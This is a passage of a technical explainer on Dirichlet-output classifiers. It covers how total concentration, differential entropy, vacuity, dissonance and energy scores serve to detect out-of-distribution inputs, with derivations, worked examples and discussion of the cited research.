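# Differential entropy and total concentration of a Dirichlet output as measures of what a classifier does not know

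## What a Dirichlet output adds to a classifier's prediction

A neural-network classifier takes an input and returns one probability for each of the K classes in its training data. Some classifiers instead return a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It gives a best estimate of the class probabilities and shows how closely the plausible values cluster around that estimate. Two numbers summarize this clustering. Total concentration is the sum of the distribution's parameters, and differential entropy measures how widely the distribution spreads. Researchers use both mainly to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which a classifier's answer deserves little trust. Whether these numbers measure what the classifier does not know is disputed.

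### Two meanings of a flat prediction

Most classifiers end in a softmax, which turns K raw scores z_1 to z_K into positive numbers that sum to 1 by dividing each e^(z_k) by the sum of all K exponentials. Suppose a three-class network returns (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The input may lie where the classes overlap, in which case the training data held plenty of similar inputs with evenly split labels, and no model could do better. Or the input may resemble nothing in the training data, and the even split means only that nothing favoured one class over another. More data of the same kind would not help with an overlap, but an unfamiliar input is a reason to collect training data from wherever it came from.

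Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, reproduced the problem on artificial data. They drew three classes from bell-shaped clouds with equally spaced centres and trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 50 units, to output a Dirichlet. When the clouds were separate, the entropy of the predicted class probabilities (a measure of how even they are) was low over the data and high elsewhere, so entropy alone was enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. They then made the clouds four times as wide. Entropy was now high both in the overlap and far from all the data, so it no longer distinguished the two regions. The differential entropy of the same network's Dirichlet stayed low over the whole training region and high outside it. The test is favourable because the training method also uses examples from outside the data, but it isolates the information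 that the class probabilities leave out.

A peaked softmax also doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps through 180 degrees. LeNet, a standard small image network, classified it correctly at small angles, but as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with a high softmax probability for the wrong digit.

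### The simplex and the Dirichlet density

The possible class-probability vectors form a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three classes. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and along each edge one class has probability zero. A softmax output is a single point in the triangle, while a Dirichlet output is a probability density over the whole triangle. In *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use the term "second-order predictors" for models that output such densities, because these are distributions over distributions.

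For a point π = (π_1, …, π_K) on the simplex, the Dirichlet density with parameters α_1 to α_K, all positive, is

Dir(π | α) = [Γ(α0) / (Γ(α_1) · … · Γ(α_K))] · π_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · π_K^(α_K − 1)

where α0 is the sum of the parameters and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. The bracket only scales the density so that it integrates to 1. The exponents decide the shape:

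- If α_k is above 1, the density falls to zero as π_k approaches zero.
- If α_k equals 1, the factor for class k disappears.
- If α_k is below 1, the density grows without limit as π_k approaches zero.

When every parameter equals 1, the factors all become 1 and every probability vector is equally likely, which gives the flat Dirichlet. Parameters below 1 shift the mass toward the corners and edges, producing a corner-heavy Dirichlet.

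The mean of the distribution is p_k = α_k/α0, which the classifier uses as its ordinary class probabilities. The variance of π_k is p_k(1 − p_k)/(α0 + 1), so for a given mean, a larger total α0 gives a tighter distribution. The mean and total together determine all K parameters, so the total is the only number a Dirichlet output adds to what a softmax supplies. Other authors call the total precision or strength, and sometimes interpret it as a count of observations.

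The total concentration α0 can be computed from an ordinary classifier's raw scores z_k. Malinin and Gales point out that setting α_k = e^(z_k) makes the Dirichlet mean identical to the softmax. Raw scores of (0, 0, 0) and (4.6, 4.6, 4.6) both give a softmax of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the Dirichlet parameters are 1 each for the first and about 100 each for the second. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss, depends only on the mean, so it does not determine the α0 of a conventionally trained network.

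### The shapes researchers want

Malinin and Gales describe what a network should output in three situations. For a clear input from a familiar region, the density should be concentrated at one corner of the simplex. For a familiar but ambiguous input, it should be concentrated at the centre, which expresses confidence that the classes are equally likely. For an unfamiliar input, it should spread over the whole simplex. They chose the flat Dirichlet for this last case by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all probability vectors as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. In the table below, the parameters are illustrative and the remaining columns follow from the formulas above.

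| Input | Shape | Parameters | α0 | Mean | Standard deviation of π_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | Tight at a corner | (98, 1, 1) | 100 | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | Tight at the centre | (100, 100, 100) | 300 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.027 |
| Unfamiliar | Spread evenly | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.236 |

The Dirichlet outputs for the ambiguous and the unfamiliar input have the same mean, so a softmax would give both inputs the same class probabilities, but their total concentrations differ by a factor of 100.

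In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of such models, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) warn that these shapes are idealised and that the usual way of training neural networks gives no incentive to produce them. They also describe a competing target for unfamiliar inputs, with the mass concentrated along the edges of the simplex instead of spread evenly across it.

Two lines of work began in 2018, and *A Survey on Dirichlet Neural Networks* describes them as simultaneous. Malinin and Gales proposed Prior Networks, which are trained on labelled data and on added examples of unfamiliar data. The target is a tight Dirichlet for labelled inputs and a flat one for unfamiliar inputs. Sensoy and colleagues proposed Evidential Deep Learning, which needs only labelled data. It replaces the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and α_k is the evidence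 for class k plus 1.

### Data, knowledge and distributional uncertainty

Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from overlapping classes or noisy labels, and it remains however much a model learns. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data of the right kind would reduce it. Many authors call the uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar input distributional uncertainty, but they disagree on whether it is a kind of knowledge uncertainty.

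In their 2018 paper Malinin and Gales kept it separate. They wrote the prediction for an input x, after training on data D, as an integral over both the class probabilities π and the network's weights θ:

P(y | x, D) = ∬ P(y | π) · p(π | x, θ) · p(θ | D) dπ dθ

Each factor represents a different kind of uncertainty. P(y | π) is the data uncertainty that remains once the class probabilities are known. The Dirichlet density p(π | x, θ) represents distributional uncertainty. The last factor, p(θ | D), represents uncertainty about the weights, which they called model uncertainty and identified with epistemic uncertainty. The full integral is intractable for a neural network, so they replaced the last factor with a single trained set of weights. A Dirichlet network of this sort therefore doesn't represent uncertainty about its own weights, and it can express missing knowledge only through the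 α_k.

A year later, Malinin and Gales (2019) changed their vocabulary in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, treating knowledge, epistemic and distributional uncertainty as names for the same thing. Ulmer and colleagues keep epistemic and distributional uncertainty separate, arguing that a model the data have not fully determined is a different problem from an input for which there is no evidence. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, count a shift between training and test data as one of four parts of epistemic uncertainty. The others are variation between training runs, the limits of a finite dataset, and a class of models too narrow to contain the truth.

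*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues for keeping them apart. As the training set grows, the range of plausible weights narrows and epistemic uncertainty about the labels shrinks, but inputs from outside the training distribution still exist. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot show that an input is familiar. The argument is sound if "epistemic" means uncertainty about weights. It has less force against Haußmann and colleagues, who define the shift component as uncertainty about where the model is valid and accept that more data from the old domain will not remove it. Much of the disagreement is over what "epistemic" means, but it matters in practice because a score built from disagreement among plausible weights and a score built from a learned α0 need not rise and fall together, even if authors give both the same name.

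### Grading a score as a detector

To test an uncertainty score, researchers mix in-distribution inputs (ones like the training data) with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, usually from a different dataset, and check whether the score separates them. Hofman and colleagues describe this test as the most common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The total α0 should be low for unfamiliar inputs, so it must first be converted to a score that rises as α0 falls, such as K/α0. The test depends only on how the score orders the inputs, so any such conversion gives the same result.

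The number of errors depends on the threshold above which an input is flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD). The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds by plotting the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged by mistake. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, against recall, the share of OOD inputs flagged. The area under that curve is AUPR, and guessing gives roughly the share of OOD inputs in the test set.

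Take six inputs, ranked from most to least suspicious:

OOD, in, OOD, in, in, in

There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input. The top OOD input ranks above all four in-distribution inputs and the other ranks above three, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. AUPR is the average of the precision at each OOD input. Precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/3 at third, so AUPR is about 0.83.

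If each in-distribution input is replaced with ten copies that have the same score, the OOD input still ranks higher in 70 of 80 pairs, so AUROC stays at 0.875. But precision at the lower-ranked OOD input drops from 2/3 to 2/12, because ten false alarms now rank above it instead of one, and AUPR falls to 0.58. This is why *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty estimation, recommends AUPR where OOD inputs are rare.

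The gap appears in real tests. Malinin and Gales, who count OOD inputs as the positive class, trained an ordinary softmax network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They tested it against SEMEION, another such set with only 1,593 images, too few for a balanced comparison. With entropy as the score, AUROC was 92.9 per cent and AUPR was 76.7 per cent. Every method they tried did worst against SEMEION, whose digits look much like MNIST's, and best against CIFAR-10, which consists of photographs of objects. An AUROC figure therefore depends on the pair of datasets as well as the score, and it does not show where to set the threshold for flagging an input.

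### One forward pass against many

Older methods produce a spread of predictions in other ways. A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random initial weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes repeated runs on the same input give different predictions. Both methods produce a set of points on the simplex, and the spread of those points serves as an estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

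The usual measure of that spread is mutual information, the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose three networks each put all their probability on a different one of three classes. Their mean prediction is uniform, with entropy ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and each network's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 1.10. If all three networks instead return (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the mean is the same, but each network's entropy is also ln 3, so the mutual information is zero. An ensemble can therefore separate ambiguity from disagreement, as a Dirichlet can.

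Ensembles and dropout take more computation than a Dirichlet network. An ensemble of five models, the size Malinin and Gales used for comparison in 2019, needs five rounds of training and five forward passes for each input. Dropout needs only one round of training but still many passes for each input. A Dirichlet network is trained once and run once per input, and its measures of spread can be computed from exact formulas, without sampling.

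Ulmer and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 networks, 50 dropout predictions and a single Dirichlet network on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. For a flower in the overlap between two species, the Dirichlet network placed its density between the corners for those two species, and most of the ensemble and dropout predictions fell there too. For a point far from all the data and roughly equidistant from the three species, the Dirichlet was almost flat, whereas the ensemble and dropout predictions still favoured two of the species. The comparison used three hand-picked test points on a small dataset, so it illustrates how the methods can differ but gives little evidence of how they behave in general.

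The older methods do not guarantee a useful spread either, since separately trained networks may agree about an unfamiliar input. In Malinin and Gales's 2018 experiments, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, mutual information from dropout reached an AUROC of 83.7 per cent, below the 90.8 per cent that plain softmax entropy achieved without sampling. But an ensemble's spread at least comes from models that fit the same data in different ways, whereas a Dirichlet's spread is another learned output whose value depends on the training loss. A Dirichlet output takes less computation than the older methods, but in the ImageNet benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, evidential models were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar images, while deep ensembles clearly beat a single ordinary network.

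## Total concentration as an amount of evidence

Authors who call α0 a number of observations take the idea from Bayesian updating. Suppose an input has fixed but unknown class probabilities π, and the prior over them is a Dirichlet with parameters β_1 to β_K. Someone then observes n labels, n_k of them for class k. Given π, that sequence has probability π_1^(n_1) · … · π_K^(n_K). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by this probability, and since both are products of powers of the π_k, the exponents add:

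posterior ∝ π_1^(β_1 + n_1 − 1) · … · π_K^(β_K + n_K − 1)

The result is again a Dirichlet, with parameters β_k + n_k. Under a flat prior every β_k equals 1, so

α_k = 1 + n_k and α0 = K + n

Each observation adds 1 to one parameter and 1 to the total. Statisticians call the parameters pseudo-counts, because the flat prior has the same effect as one imaginary observation of each class. With three classes and observed counts of 6, 3 and 0, the parameters are (7, 4, 1), the total is 12 and the mean is (0.58, 0.33, 0.08), so the unobserved class keeps a small probability.

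A neural network returns all K parameters at once from a single input, usually one that is not in the training data, without counting observations. Sensoy and colleagues suggest that patterns in the input act as observations. For example, a large circle in an image of a digit may count toward the class "zero", by an amount that training determines.

The learned total concentration need not reflect the amount of training data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024) showed that several training methods fit the network to the same kind of target, a Dirichlet with the prior parameter β_k for each wrong class and β_y + ν for the labelled class y. The constant ν does not depend on the size of the training set, whereas doubling the data would double n in the Bayesian calculation.

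Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) stayed closer to real counting in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*. Their data are networks of linked items, only some of which have labels. Each labelled item contributes evidence for its own class to every other item, and the amount falls along a bell curve as the number of links between them increases. If the curve has a width of 1, a labelled item contributes 0.24 units at a distance of one link, 0.05 at two and 0.004 at three. The sums of these contributions give each item a target Dirichlet for training, so an item far from every label gets a target with almost no evidence. The width of the curve is still a choice, and it changes how much evidence each label contributes.

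### How the total sets the spread

The variance formula given earlier follows from the same updating rule. The probability that two successive labels both belong to class k is E[π_k²]. It can also be computed one label at a time. The first label is k with probability α_k/α0, and after that observation the second is k with probability (α_k + 1)/(α0 + 1). Multiplying the two and subtracting the squared mean gives

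Var(π_k) = p_k · (α_k + 1)/(α0 + 1) − p_k² = p_k(1 − p_k)/(α0 + 1)

For a Dirichlet distribution with mean (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the standard deviation of π_1 is 0.148 when α0 is 10, 0.049 when it is 100 and 0.015 when it is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in α0 cuts the standard deviation to roughly a third.

The numerator of the variance of π_k, p_k(1 − p_k), is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, whether the next label is k. A fraction 1/(α0 + 1) of that variance comes from not knowing π, and the rest would remain even if π were known exactly. For the flat three-class Dirichlet, the fraction is a quarter. The fraction is the same for every class and every mean, so in this sense α0 measures something separate from the prediction. However, two inputs with the same α0 can have Dirichlets of quite different widths, because the absolute width also depends on the mean. With α0 at 100, the standard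 deviation of π_k is 0.050 when its mean is 0.5 and 0.014 when its mean is 0.98.

### Evidence and vacuity

Under a flat prior, the evidence e_k = α_k − 1 is just the number of observations n_k. Sensoy and colleagues combined it with subjective logic, a formalism that gives part of an opinion to each possible answer and reserves the remainder for "I do not know". Each class receives a belief mass b_k and the remainder is u:

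b_k = e_k/α0 and u = K/α0

These K + 1 numbers sum to 1. Later authors call u the vacuity.

Suppose a ten-class network outputs 4 units of evidence, all for one class. The parameters are 5 for that class and 1 for each of the other nine, so α0 = 14. The belief mass for that class is 4/14 ≈ 0.29 and the vacuity is 10/14 ≈ 0.71. Sensoy and colleagues give a case with 40 units, where α0 is 50 and vacuity is 0.2, and reducing vacuity to 0.01 takes 990 units.

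Vacuity also directly affects the prediction. The network's probability for class k is the Dirichlet mean, p_k = b_k + u/K, which is the class's belief mass plus an equal share of the vacuity. In the example with 4 units of evidence, the favoured class gets 0.29 + 0.07 = 0.36.

Vacuity depends on the number of classes and the weight of the prior, neither of which comes from the input. The same 4 units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.43 with three classes and 0.996 with a thousand, so a threshold chosen for one classifier does not carry over to another with a different number of classes. *MERIT* (2024), a method for grading liver fibrosis, uses the general form u = W/α0, where W is the total weight of the prior and α_k = e_k + a_k·W, with a_k the share of the prior that goes to class k. The usual formula sets W = K and shares it equally. With W = 2, ten classes and 4 units of evidence, α0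 is 6 and vacuity is 0.33 instead of 0.71. With no evidence, every parameter of the Dirichlet would then be 0.2, which concentrates it near the corners instead of making it flat. For given amounts of evidence, changing W changes the vacuity values but not how they rank inputs, so AUROC is unaffected.

The size of a unit also depends on the function that turns raw scores into evidence. Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, list three in common use:

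- ReLU, which keeps positive scores and replaces negative ones with zero
- softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU
- the exponential, e^z

If a network outputs ten raw scores, one equal to 4 and nine equal to −4, ReLU gives 4 units of evidence in total and a vacuity of 0.71. Softplus gives 4.2 units and almost the same vacuity. The exponential gives 54.8 units and a vacuity of 0.15. A network trained with the exponential would learn different raw scores, but its evidence would not necessarily match that of a ReLU network.

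None of these formulas ensures that vacuity is high for an unfamiliar input. *MERIT* explicitly assumes that inputs with extreme feature shifts provide no evidence. Pandey and Yu write that unfamiliar inputs should produce zero evidence in a reasonable model. Whether they do depends on how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

### Conflicting evidence

Total concentration adds up the evidence without regard to which class it supports. If a ten-class network assigns 20 units to one class, α0 is 30 and the vacuity is 0.33. Both values are the same if it assigns 10 units to each of two classes. The first prediction gives its favoured class a probability of 0.70, while the second gives its two leading classes 0.37 each.

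Subjective logic has a separate measure for conflict, called dissonance. It starts from the balance between two belief masses,

Bal(b_j, b_i) = 1 − |b_j − b_i|/(b_j + b_i)

which is 1 when they are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. For each class i, take the average balance between b_i and the other belief masses, weighted by the size of those masses. Dissonance is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by b_i. When only one class has any belief, or none has, dissonance is zero. The table applies the formula to four ways of distributing 20 units over ten classes.

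| Evidence | α0 | Vacuity | Dissonance | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for one class | 30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 15 for one, 5 for another | 30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10 for each of two | 30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 2 for each of ten | 30 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

Unlike α0, dissonance distinguishes the first three cases, but not the last two, because an even split between two classes and an even split among ten are both perfectly balanced.

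Zhao and colleagues proved that vacuity and dissonance sum to at most 1. An average balance is at most 1, so dissonance is at most the sum of the belief masses, which is 1 minus the vacuity. Both can still be substantial at once, as *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Splitting the earlier 4 units of evidence evenly between two classes gives a vacuity of 0.71 and a dissonance of 0.29, so the network has little evidence and what it has is contradictory.

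α0 does not measure conflict in the evidence, which is an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because conflict is expected for familiar inputs where classes overlap. On six graph datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that vacuity was the best score for detecting OOD items and dissonance the best for detecting misclassified ones. Those results date from 2020 and cover only graph data, and evidential models did poorly in a later ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues.

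More evidence reduces vacuity by definition, but it reduces dissonance only if it favours one class. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) nevertheless classes both as epistemic, on the grounds that more evidence reduces them. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) uses the parameters (50, 50, 50) as its example of conflict, which have a dissonance of 0.98. With much less evidence in the same proportions, such as (2, 2, 2), dissonance is only 0.5. Where classes overlap, more data adds evidence for each of them and raises dissonance, so in that case dissonance behaves like a measure of data uncertainty.

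### Why cross-entropy leaves the total open

So far the evidence has been a given quantity. In a network it has to come from training, and cross-entropy, as noted earlier, depends only on the mean. With α_k = e^(z_k), adding a constant c to every raw score multiplies α0 by e^c. The loss for an input with label y is

−log p_y = log α0 − log α_y

and the shift adds c to both terms, so it cancels. Malinin and Gales call the total "degenerate" under this loss.

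In a three-class example, raw scores of (4, −2, −2) and (0, −6, −6) both give the first class a probability of 0.995, and so the same loss, but the total concentration is 54.9 for the first set and 1.005 for the second. The first Dirichlet is fairly tight, while the second is more dispersed than the flat Dirichlet, whose total is 3.

Because c can differ from input to input, cross-entropy determines neither the scale of the totals nor their order, and an OOD test uses the order. Adding 5 to all the raw scores of one image and nothing to those of another leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, but it may reverse the order of the two totals. A c that was the same for every input would be harmless, because it would multiply all totals by the same factor and keep their order.

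Writing the output as a Dirichlet does not by itself remove the problem. Sensoy and colleagues considered a loss equal to the negative log of the correct label's probability, averaged over the Dirichlet before taking the log. The average of π_y is α_y/α0, so the loss is again log α0 − log α_y. They reported that this loss produced excessively high belief masses, and chose a training loss that also depends on the variance.

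Adding 1 to the evidence does impose a floor. If every parameter is at least 1 and the predicted class has probability p, the other K − 1 parameters sum to (1 − p)·α0 and cannot sum to less than K − 1. Hence

α0 ≥ (K − 1)/(1 − p)

A ten-class network of this kind that gives one class a probability of 0.99 must have a total concentration α0 of at least 900, and so a vacuity of at most 0.011. The loss does not constrain α0 above this minimum. If such a network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, its vacuity is necessarily low and cannot be used to detect the error.

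### The same number as an energy score

With α_k = e^(z_k), the total is the sum of the exponentiated raw scores, so

log α0 = log Σ e^(z_k)

When a network sets each Dirichlet parameter to e^(z_k), where z_k is its score for class k, the total concentration α0 is Σ e^(z_k). This sum can be computed for any softmax classifier, and researchers who were not working with Dirichlets were already using it. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) proposed the free energy E(x) = −T · log Σ e^(z_k/T) as a score for unfamiliar inputs, where T is an adjustable temperature. At T = 1, this equals −log α0, so high energy means low concentration, and the two scores rank inputs by unfamiliarity in the same order. If the network adds 1 to each exponentiated score, the total concentration becomes K + e^(−E), where K is the number of classes, and the ranking stays the same. This relationship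 does not hold if the network uses ReLU or softplus to compute evidence.

Liu and colleagues illustrated the energy score with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and two images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The highest softmax probabilities were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which convert to total concentrations of about 72,000 and 1,200. The total is about sixty times higher for the CIFAR-10 image, so it helps to tell the two images apart. Read as a count of observations, however, 1,200 would mean that the network had ample evidence about a house number it had never been trained to recognise.

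With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, using the energy score instead of the highest softmax probability reduced the average share of images wrongly accepted across six unfamiliar datasets from 51.0 to 33.0 per cent. Average AUROC, which covers all thresholds, rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 per cent, and AUROC on SVHN fell slightly. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, uses the energy score because softmax normalizes away the magnitude of the raw scores, and applies it to a trained classifier without retraining.

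The score can work even though the loss does not determine it. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, because it raises the raw score of the correct class, which dominates the sum. The gradient makes this plausible. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to z_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the correct class, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. A gradient step applied directly to the raw scores therefore pushes them apart without changing their average. Starting from (0, 0, 0), such steps can lead to (4, −2, −2), which raises the total from 3 to 54.9, but they cannot lead to (0, −6, −6), which has the same loss. Training therefore does tend to raise the total on the inputs it uses, but this tendency comes from the starting point and the optimiser, and it gives no reason to expect a low total on other inputs.

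Cross-entropy training does not support the stronger claim that the energy tracks how common an input is. The claim rests on defining a joint density p(x, y) = e^(z_y)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes it integrate to 1. Summing over the classes gives p(x) = α0/Z, so the total concentration would be proportional to the density of inputs. Liu and colleagues call their score "theoretically aligned" with that density, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats the energy as a surrogate for −log p(x). But defining a density from the raw scores does not make it match the data, because cross-entropy fits only p(y | x), from which p(x) has cancelled. Adding a constant to all of an input's scores, with a different constant for each input, could change the defined density almost arbitrarily without changing any prediction.

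In *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) derived the identity between the two quantities and gave a counterexample to the density reading. He trained a network with cross-entropy on three small, well-separated clouds of points in the plane. Accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, but the quantity that should have been the density of the data increased with distance from the clouds. A detector based on α0 would have rated the most remote points as the most familiar. Because the network used ReLU units, each raw score is a linear function of distance once a point is far enough out in a given direction. If any of these scores increases with distance, α0 grows without limit.

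Elflein also proved that changing the architecture prevents this. If the last hidden layer ends in a ReLU, all the weights after it are negative, and its output keeps growing as the input moves away from the origin in a given direction, the sum of exponentials tends to zero in that direction. Adding 1 to each exponential then makes the output tend to the flat Dirichlet. This holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee a flat output for an unfamiliar photograph, whose pixel values are in the same range as a familiar one's.

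Shen and colleagues argue that evidential models as a class are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors. The identity alone does not establish this, since it holds for any numbers z_k, however the network produced them. But it does mean that a good OOD result for α0 is no evidence for interpreting α0 as a pseudo-count, because an ordinary classifier can get the same kind of result from a number that was not trained to represent a count.

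The total is no longer arbitrary once the loss depends on it. Liu and colleagues briefly retrained their classifier with a loss that penalised energy above one limit on CIFAR-10 images and energy below another limit on images from a large outside collection. In Dirichlet terms, the penalty pushes log α0 above a minimum for the CIFAR-10 images and below a maximum for the outside ones. The average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 33.0 to 3.3 per cent.

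## Differential entropy as a measure of spread

Total concentration depends only on the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. Differential entropy, h, also depends on how that sum is divided among the classes. The ordinary entropy of a set of probabilities is the average of −ln p, and the differential entropy of a continuous distribution is the average of minus the log of its density:

h = −∫ Dir(π | α) · ln Dir(π | α) dπ

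The integral covers the simplex, using π_1 to π_(K−1) as coordinates, since the last probability is 1 minus the others.

A distribution spread evenly over a region of area V has density 1/V there, so h = ln V. For other distributions, e^h can be read as an effective area, or an effective volume when there are more than three classes. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, which is that h measures distributional uncertainty, with a low value meaning a sharper Dirichlet and a high value a more uniform one.

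### Deriving the closed form

The beta function B(α) is the integral of the unscaled Dirichlet density:

B(α) = ∫ π_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · π_K^(α_K − 1) dπ = Γ(α_1) · … · Γ(α_K) / Γ(α0)

Its reciprocal is the scaling factor in the Dirichlet density, so the log density is −ln B(α) + Σ (α_k − 1) ln π_k, and averaging its negative gives

h = ln B(α) − Σ (α_k − 1) · E[ln π_k]

The only unknown is the average of ln π_k. Differentiating π_k^(α_k − 1) with respect to α_k multiplies it by ln π_k. Differentiating the integral for B(α) and dividing by B(α) therefore gives exactly the average needed, so E[ln π_k] is the derivative of ln B(α) with respect to α_k. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of ln Γ, and since ln B(α) is the sum of the ln Γ(α_k) minus ln Γ(α0),

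E[ln π_k] = ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0)

Substituting this and collecting the terms in ψ(α0) gives the closed form, which also appears in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis:

h = ln B(α) + (α0 − K) · ψ(α0) − Σ (α_k − 1) · ψ(α_k)

The digamma function ψ(x) is close to ln x for large x. *One step entropy variation in sequential sampling of species* (2023) places it between ln x − 1/x and ln x − 1/(2x). Because ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x, it falls toward −∞ like −1/x as x approaches zero.

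For (10, 10, 10), ln B(α) is 3 ln(9!) − ln(29!) = −32.85. The other two terms combine to 27 · (ψ(30) − ψ(10)). The recurrence gives ψ(30) − ψ(10) = 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/29 = 1.1327, so these terms contribute 30.58 and h = −2.27. The effective area is e^(−2.27) ≈ 0.10, about a fifth of the triangle's area of 0.5.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) misprints the differential entropy formula, with α_k − K instead of α_k − 1 in the last sum. The misprinted formula would give h = +11.24 for (10, 10, 10), which is impossible because h is negative for every three-class Dirichlet.

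### The maximum at the flat Dirichlet

Malinin and Gales proposed h as a score for Prior Networks because it is highest when all class-probability vectors are equally likely. To prove this, write f for any density on the simplex and u for the flat one. When every parameter is 1, the scaling factor is Γ(K) = (K − 1)!, so u equals (K − 1)! everywhere. Since ln t is never greater than t − 1,

∫ f · ln(u/f) dπ ≤ ∫ f · (u/f − 1) dπ = 1 − 1 = 0

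The left-hand side equals ln((K − 1)!) + h, because ln u is a constant and −∫ f ln f is h. Therefore

h ≤ −ln((K − 1)!)

with equality only when f is flat. The maximum is −ln 2 = −0.69 for three classes and −ln(9!) = −12.80 for ten. The proof doesn't use the form of the Dirichlet, so no other distribution over class probabilities can exceed this value either.

The gap between h and its maximum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the Dirichlet from the flat one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Ranking inputs from highest to lowest h is therefore the same as ranking them by how close their Dirichlets are to the flat one.

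### An approximation for large parameters

When all the parameters are large, the Dirichlet resembles a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. A normal distribution in K − 1 dimensions with covariance matrix Σ has entropy

½ ln((2πe)^(K−1) · det Σ)

The Dirichlet's variances are p_k(1 − p_k)/(α0 + 1), and the covariance between classes j and k is −p_j · p_k/(α0 + 1). For the K − 1 free coordinates, the determinant of this matrix is the product of all K means divided by (α0 + 1)^(K−1). Substituting it gives

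h ≈ ((K − 1)/2) · ln(2πe) + ½ Σ ln p_k − ((K − 1)/2) · ln(α0 + 1)

For (10, 10, 10), the three terms are 2.84, −1.65 and −3.43. They sum to −2.24, and the exact value is −2.27. The approximation is worse when some parameters are small. For (98, 1, 1), it gives −6.39, while the exact value is −7.21. It always overestimates the entropy, because a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance.

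The last term of the formula falls as the total concentration α0 rises. The middle term depends only on the mean. It is highest when all classes have the same probability, and it drops as any class probability approaches zero. So of two Dirichlets with the same large α0, the one with the more even mean has the higher h.

The mean can have a large effect on the entropy. With three classes, moving it from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) lowers the middle term by 2.97, which reduces the entropy as much as multiplying α0 + 1 by 19. With ten classes, moving it from an even split to 0.99 for one class, with the remainder shared equally, has the same effect as multiplying α0 + 1 by 70.

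For the three illustrative outputs from the opening section, h is −0.69 for the flat Dirichlet, −4.52 for the ambiguous input, (100, 100, 100), and −7.21 for the clear input, (98, 1, 1). Both familiar inputs are well below the flat value, as they should be, but the ambiguous one has a higher h than the clear one even though its total concentration is three times as large. Malinin and Gales remark that differential entropy "also captures elements of data uncertainty", which it does through the middle term.

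### Evidence that raises the entropy

Because h depends on the mean as well as the total, new evidence can raise it. *Probabilistic Decoupling of Labels in Classification* (2020) derives the rate at which h changes with one parameter:

∂h/∂α_i = (α0 − K) · ψ′(α0) − (α_i − 1) · ψ′(α_i)

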